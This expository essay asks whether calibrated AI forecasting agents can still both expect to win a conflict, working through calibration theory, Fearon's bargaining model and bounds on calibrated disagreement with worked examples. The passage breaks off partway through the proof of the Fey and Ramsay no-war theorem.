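# Whether well-calibrated AI agents can still be jointly overoptimistic about a conflict

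## What do calibration and joint overoptimism mean?

A forecaster is calibrated when the events it rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Two parties to a contest are jointly overoptimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. The literature on war calls this mutual optimism and often counts it among the causes of war. Developers can reward AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, for stating calibrated probabilities during training. If such agents advised on conflicts or took part in them, would calibration prevent joint overoptimism?

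### A record of forecasts

Weather forecasting gave the idea its classic form. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), described the test. Collect all the days on which a forecaster gave rain a probability close to, say, 30%, and work out the share of those days on which it rained. Do the same for the other values and plot the shares against the forecasts. If the points lie on the diagonal, the forecaster is well calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of recent theory, state the condition for any predictor of yes-or-no events: among the cases that receive the value v, the average outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) must equal v. For an agent that forecasts its own victories, this becomes

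P(win | forecast = p) = p, for every p that the agent uses.

Take two invented agents with a hundred contests each. They state the same forecasts, and only their results differ.

| Win forecast | Contests | Wins, calibrated agent | Wins, overoptimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 8 (40%) |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 24 (60%) |

Calibration has to hold separately for each forecast value. Suppose a third agent won 16 of the 40 contests it rated at 0.2, 10 of the 20 it rated at 0.5 and 24 of the 40 it rated at 0.8. Its 50 wins would match the total its forecasts imply, but it would still be badly calibrated. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, prefers a looser definition, on which forecasts are calibrated for a chosen set of events if their sum equals the number of events that occur. The third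 agent meets this definition for all 100 contests, but not for the 40 it rated at 0.8, where its forecasts sum to 32 and it won 24.

An agent can pass the strict test without being able to tell one contest from another. If it says 50% before every contest and wins half of them, it is perfectly calibrated. Dawid made this point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, and the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) give a predictor that always outputs 0.5 as an example of one that is calibrated but completely uninformative. The predictor that Gopalan and Hu call Bayes optimal is also perfectly calibrated, but it gives the correct probability for every combination of attributes it can observe. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out that some randomised procedures achieve calibration over a long run without any knowledge of what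 generates the outcomes.

What separates these forecasters is informativeness: how well their forecasts sort the contests they will win from the contests they will lose. A common overall measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It splits into two parts. If w is the agent's actual win rate among contests with forecast p, then

Brier score = average of (p − w)² + average of w(1 − w).

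The (p − w)² part measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated agent. The w(1 − w) part, which statisticians call refinement, shrinks as the win rates move toward 0 or 1. The agent that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, and the calibrated agent in the table scores 0.178. The overoptimistic agent scores 0.202, of which only 0.022 comes from miscalibration, so it forecasts better than the agent that always predicts 50%, even though that agent is calibrated.

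Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, not of a single forecast. If an agent gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning and loses, that loss doesn't show whether the forecast was calibrated, because an agent whose 0.8 forecasts are calibrated still loses one time in five. For a single event, Höltgen's sum condition could hold only if the forecast were exactly 0 or 1. In Höltgen's account, calibrated forecasts predict how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. *The Calibration Question* (1984), a philosophy paper, similarly treats calibration as a characteristic of an assessor's whole body of opinion rather than of an opinion about a particular event.

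An agent's confidence in its own calibration is also weak evidence that it is calibrated, so outsiders have to check its forecasts against the results. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's results before making the next forecast, must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run, however bad its record so far.

An agent's forecast usually leaves out some of what the agent has seen, so it can be calibrated and still wrong given that information. Suppose good and bad scouting reports are equally common, and an agent wins 70% of its contests after good reports and 30% after bad ones. If it always puts its chance of winning at 0.5, it is calibrated because it wins half the time overall, but its forecast is too low after good reports and too high after bad ones. The ordinary definition requires only calibration given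 the stated forecast. *Refinement as a Service* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration given the underlying signal, which implies calibration given the forecast, though the reverse can fail when different signals lead to the same forecast. The distinction matters when agents hold different information.

### Two forecasts of one contest

Agreement, unlike calibration, relates two agents' forecasts of the same event. Suppose two agents face a contest that exactly one of them will win. Let f1 and f2 be their win forecasts, the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 give to their own victories. The agents agree when f1 + f2 = 1, for example when agent 1 gives itself 0.7 and agent 2 gives itself 0.3. The excess, f1 + f2 − 1, measures how far they are from agreement. A positive excess is joint overoptimism, and a negative excess is joint pessimism, as when each side gives itself 0.4.

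Computing an excess doesn't require a track record, and the result doesn't show whether the predictors are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu remark in a footnote that one calibrated predictor may put the chance of rain at 60% while another puts it at 30%. They see no contradiction, since each predictor averages over its own group of days.

### What each side would accept

The standard explanation of why an excess matters comes from a model of war as a costly lottery, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made central to the study of conflict. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide peacefully in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and each side bears a cost, c1 for agent 1 and c2 for agent 2. The costs are in units of the prize, so a cost of 0.1 means that a side loses a tenth of what the prize is worth to it by fighting. Costs can therefore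 be high in a minor dispute even if neither side expects much damage.

Fearon begins with a single chance of victory that both sides know. The same steps work with each side's own belief:

1. Agent 1 expects f1 − c1 from fighting, so it accepts a share x of the prize only if x ≥ f1 − c1.
2. Agent 2 expects f2 − c2. It would receive 1 − x, so it accepts only if 1 − x ≥ f2 − c2, which is the same as x ≤ 1 − f2 + c2.
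3. Some x satisfies both conditions only if f1 − c1 ≤ 1 − f2 + c2.

Rearranged, the condition is

f1 + f2 ≤ 1 + c1 + c2.

The divisions that both sides prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. It exists as long as the excess is smaller than the two costs together, and its width is c1 + c2 minus the excess. (When the excess exactly equals the costs, one division remains, and both sides are indifferent between it and war.) With costs of 0.1 each:

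| f1 | f2 | Excess | Agent 1's minimum | Agent 2's minimum | Range for agent 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

Suppose each side expects to lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. If each forecasts a 0.8 chance of winning, each will settle for no less than 0.7 of the prize, and no split can give both that much. If each forecasts a 0.55 chance, they are still jointly overoptimistic, but the expected losses from fighting exceed their disagreement, so both would accept an even split. Joint overoptimism is therefore dangerous only above a threshold, which is low when the losses from fighting are small.

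Fearon illustrates the same point with two players who can split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

The calculation above assumes that the sides are neutral toward risk and can divide the prize finely. If they dislike gambling, the range grows. Fearon thinks the divisibility assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because parties can add side payments or take turns, and he mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. His own version also assumes that the sides know there is some true probability of victory. Dawid doubts that the "true" probability of rain on a single day is a useful notion. The inequality does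 not depend on whether a true probability exists, because it contains only the two sides' beliefs and costs.

A missing bargaining range means that no settlement is acceptable to both sides given their current beliefs. Whether they would fight also depends on what each learns from the other's refusal to settle.

### Where the excess comes from

The historian Geoffrey Blainey put conflicting estimates at the centre of his explanation of war. Fearon quotes his claim that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Blainey's *The Causes of War* was first published in 1973. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the fourth edition (2025), Lehmann quotes Blainey's observation that opposing leaders each expected victory, "a result which was obviously impossible." Strictly, both sides can expect to win even though they can't both do so.

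Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, note that the mutual optimism explanation for war does not require each side to think it is the favourite, only that their estimates be inconsistent. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 sum to 1.1, just as 0.55 and 0.55 do. At least one forecast must be above 0.5 for the sum to exceed 1. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 looks like a case of unequal confidence. According to the histories that Fearon cites, many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, while few senior Japanese leaders seem to have been highly confident of winning. The Japanese navy asked for a two-week delay to even the odds at sea.

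Blainey blamed such estimates on moods, patriotic fervour, and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. These factors bias a side towards more confidence in victory than its evidence supports. Fearon adds that war is complicated, so analysts in two countries may reach different conclusions from the same facts. He classes this as bounded rationality, a limit on how well people reason.

Private information can produce an excess even when neither side reasons badly. One side knows something about the contest that the other does not, such as the state of its troops or an ally's intentions. In the Japanese case, one of Fearon's sources suggests that the Russians' low opinion of the Japanese army may have come from its deliberate secrecy. The British, as Japan's recent allies, had a better idea of the army's strength.

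Theorists isolate this source of disagreement by assuming a common prior, which means that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Fearon takes this assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi, and Fey and Ramsay explain how it works. Both sides start with the same probability distribution over all the ways the situation might be. Facts that are open to everyone, such as that Britain is an island, change both sides' estimates together. When only one side knows something, such as the capabilities and tactics of German units on the eve of the Second World War, that side revises its forecast and the other has no reason to.

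The assumption is strong, and real governments surely violate it, but it shows what remains once bias is gone. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) lists psychological bias, nationalist fervour and private information as possible sources of inflated expectations. An excess of 0.6 closes the bargaining range whatever its source, but the remedy depends heavily on the source. An agent biased toward its own victory loses more often than it forecasts, which shows up in its record.

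That suggests a quick argument. Overoptimism means expecting to win more often than one does. A calibrated agent wins as often as it expects to, at every level of confidence. So two calibrated agents cannot both expect to win the same fight, and training AI agents to be calibrated would remove Blainey's cause of war.

Some arithmetic seems to support this. Suppose two agents meet in 100 contests, each with one winner, and each agent always gives itself an 80% chance of winning. For both to be calibrated, each would have to win 80 contests. That would take 160 wins and there are only 100, so at least one agent must be miscalibrated.

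The reasoning is correct for that pair, but those agents never change their forecasts, and agents with private information do. In *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, Burdzy and Pitman (2019) study two experts who share a prior and receive different information. Each expert's opinion meets the calibration condition, but their opinions about the same event can still be far apart.

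## Can two calibrated agents both expect to win, and how often?

Two calibrated agents can both expect to win if they have different information. Suppose two agents meet in 800 disputes, each with one winner. Before each dispute, each agent receives a private report that its own prospects are either strong or weak. The reports and results are as follows.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 2's report | Disputes | Agent 1 wins | Agent 2 wins |
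|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| strong | weak | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| weak | strong | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Agent 1 sees only its own report. It has a strong report in 500 disputes and wins 400 of them, so it gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning when its report is strong. It has a weak report in the other 300 and loses them all, so it gives itself no chance when its report is weak. The same figures hold for Agent 2 and its own report. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, and neither could forecast better using only its own report.

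Yet in 200 of the 800 disputes both agents say 0.8, which is an excess of 0.6.

The quick argument against this mistakenly treated an agent's average win rate at a given forecast as its win rate in every contest with that forecast. Agent 1's 80% is an average over the 500 disputes in which it has a strong report. Of these, 60% are certain wins and 40% are even fights, and agent 1 can't tell which kind it is in. Its forecast is therefore too low for the certain wins and too high for the even fights. The same is true of agent 2 when it has a strong report, and the even fights are the same 200 disputes for both agents.

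An outsider who saw both forecasts could tell the three groups apart and would know that two forecasts of 0.8 mean even odds. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) use a similar case with weather forecasters to show that two calibrated forecasts together can be more informative than either alone. They divide a period into three equal blocks of days. Expert 1 puts the chance of rain at 1/3 in the first two blocks and 2/3 in the third, while expert 2 puts it at 2/3 in the first block and 1/3 in the other two. If both experts are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the first block, on none in the second and on 2/3 in the third.

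This example becomes a contest if rain stands for a victory by agent 1. In the third block, agent 1 gives itself a 2/3 chance of winning, while agent 2 gives agent 1 a 1/3 chance and itself 2/3. The two agents' chances of winning add up to 4/3, an excess of 1/3. Agent 1 wins 2/3 of these contests, so its forecast is right even for someone who knows both forecasts, and only agent 2 overestimates its own chance. Two agents can therefore be jointly overoptimistic when only one of them is wrong about the contest at hand.

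### Why the average excess is zero

Calibration does impose a limit over the whole set of contests. Let p be the share of contests that agent 1 wins. A calibrated agent wins as often as it forecasts at every level, so its average forecast equals its overall win rate:

average of f1 = p, and average of f2 = 1 − p.

The average excess is therefore p + (1 − p) − 1 = 0. In the example, the excess is +0.6 in the 200 disputes where both reports are strong. In the other 600, one agent reports 0.8 and the other reports 0, so the excess is −0.2. These cancel because 200 × 0.6 = 600 × 0.2 = 120.

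Calibrated agents can't be jointly overoptimistic on average, provided that both agents' averages cover the same contests. If they are together too optimistic in some contests, they must be together too pessimistic in others. But a few contests with large joint overoptimism can offset many with slight joint pessimism. The pessimistic cases may go unnoticed, because two sides that both expect to do slightly badly can easily settle.

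The zero average implies that if two agents' forecasts of winning the same contests add up to more than 1 on average, at least one agent is miscalibrated.

### How often can both be confident?

In the example, both agents report a 0.8 chance of winning in a quarter of disputes. No arrangement of reports could raise that share to a half, because of how many losses that would require.

Let q be a confidence level above 1/2. Let s1 be the share of contests in which agent 1 gives itself at least a q chance of winning, s2 the share in which agent 2 does, and b the share in which both do.

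1. Every contest has a loser. So in each of the contests counted in b, one agent loses after giving itself a chance of at least q.
2. Agent 1 is calibrated, so it loses at most a fraction 1 − q of the contests in which it was that confident. Those losses make up at most (1 − q)s1 of all contests. Agent 2's make up at most (1 − q)s2.
3. The contests in b all appear among these losses, so b ≤ (1 − q)(s1 + s2).
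4. Adding s1 and s2 counts the contests in b twice and every other contest at most once, so s1 + s2 ≤ 1 + b.
5. Together these give b ≤ (1 − q)(1 + b), and solving for b gives

b ≤ (1 − q)/q.

Burdzy and Pitman prove the inequality in step 3, stated in terms of two experts judging one event. The last step, from that inequality to the ceiling (1 − q)/q, is not in their paper, but it needs only the counting in line 4.

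| Both agents say at least | Largest possible share of contests | Excess if both say exactly this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 66.7% | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 0.8 |

The 800 disputes exactly reach the ceiling for 0.8, and the same design can reach the ceiling for every other level. Both agents have strong reports in a share b of disputes, and each wins half of those. In half of the remaining disputes, only agent 1 has a strong report, and it wins. In the other half, only agent 2 has a strong report, and it wins. Each agent then wins 1/(1 + b) of the disputes in which its report is strong, which is 0.75 when b is one third and 0.9 when b is one ninth.

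The maximum share of contests in which two calibrated agents can both put their chance of winning at q is zero when q = 1. So Fearon's two players, who are each certain of winning, can't both be calibrated if such contests make up more than a negligible share of the total. But two calibrated agents could each put their chance at 60% in as many as two contests out of three, even though those estimates contradict each other.

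The ceiling doesn't depend on symmetry. Suppose agent 2 is stronger, wins 640 of 800 disputes and receives no reports, so it always forecasts a 0.8 chance of winning. Agent 1 receives a strong report in 200 disputes, wins 160 of them and loses the other 600 disputes. It forecasts 0.8 after a strong report and 0 otherwise. Both agents are calibrated, and both forecast 0.8 in 200 disputes, again a quarter of the total. Agent 1 knows everything that agent 2 knows. When both are confident, agent 2's forecast is too high, because it wins only 40 of those 200 disputes.

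Real agents are only roughly calibrated. If an agent's win rate can fall short of its forecast by up to ε, it loses up to 1 − q + ε of its confident contests, and by the same steps the ceiling becomes (1 − q + ε)/(q − ε). For forecasts of 0.8 and a shortfall of 5 percentage points, the ceiling rises from 25% to 33.3%. Small calibration errors therefore raise the limit on joint overoptimism noticeably but don't remove it.

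A more general condition determines exactly which pairs of forecasts can come from calibrated agents with a common prior. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a quantitative form of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose we choose one group of contests using only agent 1's forecasts and a second group using only agent 2's. We then add up how many wins for agent 1 each agent's forecasts imply in its own group. The first total can exceed the second by no more than the number of contests that are in the first group but not the second. Both totals are correct because both agents are calibrated, so any extra wins for agent 1 must come from those contests.

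Agent 1 gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning in 500 of the 800 disputes, and agent 2 does the same in 500. Agent 1's forecasts imply that it wins 400 disputes in its group, while agent 2's forecasts imply that agent 1 wins 100 in the other group. The difference between these totals can't exceed the number of disputes that are only in agent 1's group. Both numbers are 300, so the forecasts just meet this condition. If the two groups contain the same disputes, the totals must be equal. This is the case Aumann described, in which agents with a common prior can't disagree when their forecasts are common knowledge. As Arieli and colleagues explain, the statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed in 1995 that the condition is also sufficient, meaning that any pair of forecast records that meets it for every choice of groups can arise from some pair of private reports.

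### Disagreement in either direction

Most of the mathematical literature is about how far apart two forecasts of the same event can be, regardless of which forecaster is more hopeful. Its results apply here if the event is a victory for agent 1. Agent 1 gives that event probability f1, and agent 2 gives it 1 − f2. The difference is f1 + f2 − 1, which is the excess. A gap of 0.8 between the two forecasts is therefore an excess of either +0.8 or −0.8.

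Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, found the exact limit on such gaps. For any δ below 1/2, the share of contests in which the two forecasts differ by 1 − δ or more is at most

2δ/(1 + δ),

and some pair of calibrated agents reaches it. An earlier result had a limit of 5δ, for δ up to 0.1. The probabilist Jim Pitman then found a short proof of 2δ, which rests on the same count of losses as the ceiling above: if two forecasts are that far apart, one of them is badly wrong, and a calibrated forecaster is badly wrong only rarely. For a gap of 0.9 the three limits are 50%, 20% and 18.2%. The last small improvement needed a long proof.

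If one agent knows everything the other knows, disagreement is less common. Burdzy and Pitman show that its probability is then at most δ.

| Forecasts differ by at least | Limit for any calibrated pair | Limit if one agent knows all that the other knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57.1% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 18.2% | 10% |

These percentages are higher than the ones for two confident agents, partly because they count joint pessimism. A set of 600 contests built on Burdzy and Pal's own example reaches the limit for a gap of 0.8:

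| f1 | f2 | Contests | Winner | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 400 | agent 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | agent 1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | agent 1 | +0.8 |

Agent 1 gives itself a 0.2 chance of winning in 500 contests and wins 100 of them. It gives itself a chance of 1 in the other 100 and wins them all. Agent 2 gives itself a 0.8 chance in 500 contests and wins 400 of them. It gives itself a chance of 0 in the other 100 and loses them all. The two agents' estimates of Agent 1's chance of winning differ by 0.8 in a third of the 600 contests, but the agents are jointly overoptimistic in only half of those, or a sixth of the total.

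The other reason for the higher percentages is that an excess can come from unequal confidence. Suppose agent 1 wins 60% of contests and always says 0.6, while agent 2 knows the outcome in advance. In the 40% of contests that agent 2 wins, the forecasts are 0.6 and 1, so the excess is 0.6. The excess is the same when both agents say 0.8, but calibrated agents can both say 0.8 in at most 25% of contests. A rule that flagged only pairs in which both agents consider themselves strong favourites would therefore miss the more frequent case.

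Making the forecasts statistically independent barely lowers the limit. Burdzy and Pitman conjectured that the limit for independent forecasts is 2δ(1 − δ), and *A combinatorial proof of the Burdzy-Pitman conjecture* (2022) proved it. For a gap of 0.8, that is 32%, compared with 33.3% in general.

The limit jumps when the gap between the forecasts falls to 0.5. As δ rises towards 1/2, 2δ/(1 + δ) rises towards 2/3, so forecasts that differ by slightly more than 0.5 can occur in at most about two thirds of contests. But forecasts that differ by exactly 0.5 can occur in every contest. This happens when each agent wins half the contests, agent 1 always forecasts 0.5, and agent 2 always knows the outcome and forecasts 0 or 1.

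The jump occurs because two calibrated agents can differ by exactly 0.5 in every contest, but not by more. If two forecasts of one event differ by more than 0.5, one must be above 0.5 and the other below it, so exactly one agent picks the winner. If that happened in every contest, the two agents' rates of picking the winner would add up to 100%. But a calibrated agent that never forecasts exactly 0.5 picks the winner more than half the time, so the two rates would have to add up to more than 100%. When the gap is exactly 0.5, one agent can forecast 0.5 and pick no winner, which removes the contradiction.

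### How large is the disagreement on average?

Limits on the frequency of large gaps don't give the typical size of a gap. Burdzy and Pitman also give a limit on the average absolute excess, which counts overoptimism and pessimism alike. If agent 1 wins a share p of contests, the average is at most

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 1/2. The derivation starts from an older result about the higher of two calibrated forecasts of one event, which can average at most p(2 − p). The gap between two numbers is twice the higher one minus their sum. The forecasts each average p, so the average gap is at most 2p(2 − p) − 2p = 2p(1 − p).

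In the 800 disputes p is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5. The actual average size of the excess is (200 × 0.6 + 600 × 0.2)/800 = 0.3. The positive and negative excesses cancel, so exactly half of this average comes from joint overoptimism. Averaged over all contests, overoptimism between calibrated agents is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the sides are evenly matched and 0.09 when p = 0.9.

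A pair with one ignorant agent and one fully informed agent reaches the limit. The ignorant agent knows only the overall win rate, p, so it always forecasts p, while the informed agent forecasts 0 or 1. If agent 1 is the ignorant one, the excess is p when agent 2 wins and −(1 − p) when agent 1 wins.

Arieli and colleagues prove geometrically that the same pair has the largest average *squared* gap, p(1 − p). They treat each forecaster's whole record as a point in space, and the average squared difference between two records as the squared distance between their points. A calibrated agent's errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, so the lines from its point to the ignorant forecaster's point and the perfect forecaster's point meet at a right angle. All points with that property lie on a sphere whose diameter runs from the ignorant point to the perfect point. Two points on a sphere can't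 be farther apart than its diameter, and the squared length of this diameter is p(1 − p).

The ignorant and informed pair does not maximise every measure of the gap. An excess below the cost of fighting leaves a bargaining range, so one large gap can matter more than several small ones. Raising each gap to a power before averaging gives large gaps more weight. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) shows that, for evenly matched sides, the ignorant and informed pair has the highest average for powers up to about 2.26. At the third power, Arieli and colleagues give a pair that beats it. In a quarter of contests, agent 1 puts its own chance of winning at 2/3 and agent 2 puts its own at 1. In another quarter, they put their chances at 0 and 1/3, and in the remaining half they agree. This pair has a gap of 2/3 in half the contests, while the ignorant and informed pair has a gap of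 1/2 in all of them. Kravchenko's *Coherent distributions* (2024) finds the maximum for every power in the evenly matched case, which answers a question that Burdzy and Pitman had left open.

### More than two forecasters

A government usually hears from several advisers, and in future some of them may be AI agents. Suppose that n calibrated agents with a common prior and different information all forecast whether their side will win. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, extended Burdzy and Pal's theorem to this case. The share of contests in which some two of the n forecasts differ by g or more, for g above 1/2, is at most

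n(1 − g)/(2 − g), or 100% if that is smaller.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of agents until it reaches 100%. An earlier theorem gives the largest possible average gap between the highest and lowest forecasts.

| Agents | Most contests with two forecasts 0.8 or more apart | Largest average spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.586 |
| 4 | 66.7% | 0.672 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0.75 |
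| 6 | 100% | 0.8 |

Six advisers can each be calibrated and still disagree sharply in every contest. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (2022) measures disagreement by the variance among the forecasts and finds that, for an even number of agents, it is largest when half know the outcome and half know nothing. This kind of split no longer gives the largest variance when the number of agents is odd.

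A leader who always adopts the most hopeful of several calibrated forecasts will be overoptimistic, unless the advisers always agree. Each adviser's forecasts average out to the side's win rate, so the highest forecasts average more than that. For a side that wins half its contests, the formula that Burdzy and Pitman quote allows the most hopeful of two forecasts to average 0.75 and the most hopeful of five to average 0.9. Blainey's leaders surrounded by yes-men could therefore be overoptimistic even with honest, calibrated advisers, if they always chose the most hopeful forecast.

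### What better information does

Three cases with evenly matched sides show that better information need not reduce disagreement steadily.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Forecasts (f1, f2) | Excess | Average absolute excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignorant | ignorant | always (0.5, 0.5) | always 0 | 0 |
| ignorant | fully informed | (0.5, 1) or (0.5, 0) | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 |
| fully informed | fully informed | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | always 0 | 0 |

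Every agent in the table is calibrated. In the first row, neither agent knows the outcome, and they don't disagree. In the second, one agent knows the outcome, and their average disagreement is the largest that calibration permits. In the third, both know the outcome, and they agree again. On the sphere, two ignorant agents are both at one end of the diameter, and two fully informed agents are both at the other. When only one agent knows the outcome, the two are at opposite ends.

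The rise and fall also appears when both sides improve together. Arieli and colleagues consider two agents who each receive a private report that points to the right outcome with probability r, with independent errors. Each agent puts its chance of winning at r if its report is favourable and at 1 − r otherwise. Both agents receive favourable reports in a share r(1 − r) of contests, and both receive unfavourable reports equally often.

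| Accuracy of each report | Contests with joint overoptimism | Excess in those contests | Average absolute excess, all contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | – | 0 |
| 60% | 24% | 0.2 | 0.096 |
| 70% | 21% | 0.4 | 0.168 |
| 80% | 16% | 0.6 | 0.192 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.8 | 0.144 |
| 100% | none | – | 0 |

If reports are uninformative, both agents ignore them and don't disagree. Once reports carry some information, greater accuracy makes it rarer for both agents to expect to win. When they do, though, the excess (the amount by which their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1) is larger, because each agent has more reason to trust its own report. The average excess, counting all other cases as zero, is highest when reports are about 79% accurate. The most dangerous level of accuracy depends on how much the agents would lose by fighting. If a dispute turns violent only when the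 excess is above 0.5, reports that are 80% accurate can lead to violence, but reports that are 70% accurate can't.

The assumption of independent errors matters somewhat. Arieli and colleagues work out how often two agents' reports can conflict when each agent says only r or 1 − r. At an accuracy of 80%, joint overoptimism can then occur in up to 20% of contests, compared with 16% for independent errors and the ceiling of 25% for any design. They also describe a pair of agents with forecasts of 1/3 and 2/3, in which an agent with the higher forecast should assign a probability of 2/3 to the other disagreeing with it. In a contest, a calibrated agent can therefore expect to win while thinking that its opponent probably expects to win too.

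The effect of new information depends on whether it brings the two agents' knowledge closer together or drives it further apart. When one agent knows everything the other knows, the average squared excess equals the difference between their Brier scores. For example, in an evenly matched rivalry, an ignorant agent scores 0.25 and a fully informed one scores 0. The excess is always plus or minus 0.5, so its square is 0.25, which matches the difference in scores. Any private improvement by the better-informed agent widens this difference, while improvement by the other agent narrows it, as long as that agent learns only what the better-informed one already knows.

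*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post about states that use AI to forecast, suggests that if a great power gains a large boost in militarily relevant prediction and a small power does not, war between them would become less likely, considering only the effect on private information. That is plausible if the boost mostly reveals what the small power already knows about its own forces. If it reveals things that neither side knew, such as how a new weapon would perform, the great power's forecast moves away from the small power's, and they disagree more. The post adds that better prediction need not reduce private information, because states have a motive to create uncertainty and may look for new forms of secrecy.

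Information about the stakes, rather than the chance of winning, can have a different effect. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a confrontation in which each side privately estimates how much it would gain by winning and decides how far to escalate before it concedes. If neither concedes before a random disaster strikes, both get nothing. When the two sides start out alike and both come to know their own stakes better, a peaceful end becomes more likely. Sides that discover they have little to gain concede sooner and sides that discover they have a lot to gain hold out longer, but the first effect is larger because a single concession ends the confrontation. Every such improvement helps, so there is no rise and fall here. A small improvement on one side alone has half the effect if the sides start out alike, but it can make peace less likely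 if they start out unequal.

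## Would calibrated agents go to war over such a disagreement?

Two calibrated agents that each put their chance of winning at 0.8 may still decide not to fight. Each forecast is based only on what that agent knows. The opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that it also has favorable information, and an agent that takes this into account will lower its forecast. Fey and Ramsay argue that joint overoptimism will not lead rational opponents to war if they fully apply this reasoning.

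### The dice game

Their example is a bet in which Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own result, and then decide whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher roll gains 1 and the other loses 1, while a tie is worth nothing. Each also pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either declines, both get 0.

| Alice's roll | Chance of winning | Expected gain before the fee | Chance of winning if Bob has 4 or more | Expected gain before the fee if Bob has 4 or more |
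|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | −0.17 | 0% | −1 |
| 4 | 50% | +0.17 | 0% | −0.67 |
| 5 | 67% | +0.50 | 33% | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | +0.83 | 67% | +0.67 |

If Alice and Bob each consider only their own roll, each plays with a 4, 5 or 6. Alice's forecasts are calibrated, since a 5, for example, does beat Bob's roll two times in three. When she rolls a 4 or more, her average forecast is a two-thirds chance of victory. But Bob agrees to play only when he also has a 4 or more. Of the nine combinations that both would accept, Alice wins three, Bob wins three and three are ties, so she wins only a third of the games they play. Before the fee, each player expects to gain 0.5 on average but gains an average of zero.

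Suppose Alice now works out when Bob will play. With a 4 she can't win, so she declines. A 5 only breaks even before the fee, and once Bob has stopped playing his 4s it can only tie or lose, so she declines with a 5 too. If both play only with a 6, every game is a tie and each pays a fee, so neither plays at all.

The same reasoning applies to the 800 disputes in which an agent with a strong report gives itself a 0.8 chance of winning. Suppose each agent loses 0.1 by fighting, fighting happens only if both agree to it, and the alternative is an equal split, worth 0.5 to each. With a strong report, fighting seems worth 0.7. But an agent with a weak report expects to lose and never agrees, so a willing opponent must have a strong report too. In the 200 disputes where both reports are strong, each agent wins half the time, and fighting is worth only 0.4. The agents should therefore take the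 equal split.

What matters for the decision to fight is the agent's chance of winning given both its own report and the opponent's consent.

### The no-war theorem

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem extends this result from dice to a large class of conflicts. It assumes the following:

- The two sides have a common prior.
- Each side's information is consistent. It never rules out the true situation, and it draws every conclusion that its information allows, including conclusions from reports it did not receive.
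- War is public, so both sides know when it is about to happen.
- Fighting costs both sides something, while a settlement divides the whole prize.
- War happens only if both sides stand firm. Either side can force a settlement instead.
- The terms of the settlement can depend on the situation, such as the balance of forces, but not on which side backed down.

Under these assumptions, war never occurs in equilibrium, meaning when neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The proof supposes that war does occur in some set of situations, W, and derives a contradiction:

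1. Side 1 could have settled in every situation in W. Since it fought, its forecast of victory minus its expected cost must be at least as large as the share it expected from settling.
2. Side 1 knows when war is about to happen. If it can't tell two situations apart, then either both are in W or neither is. So W consists of complete groups of situations that look the same to side 1.
3. The inequality in step 1 holds in each of these groups, so it also holds on average over W.
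4. The same is true of side 2, and its average covers the same set W.
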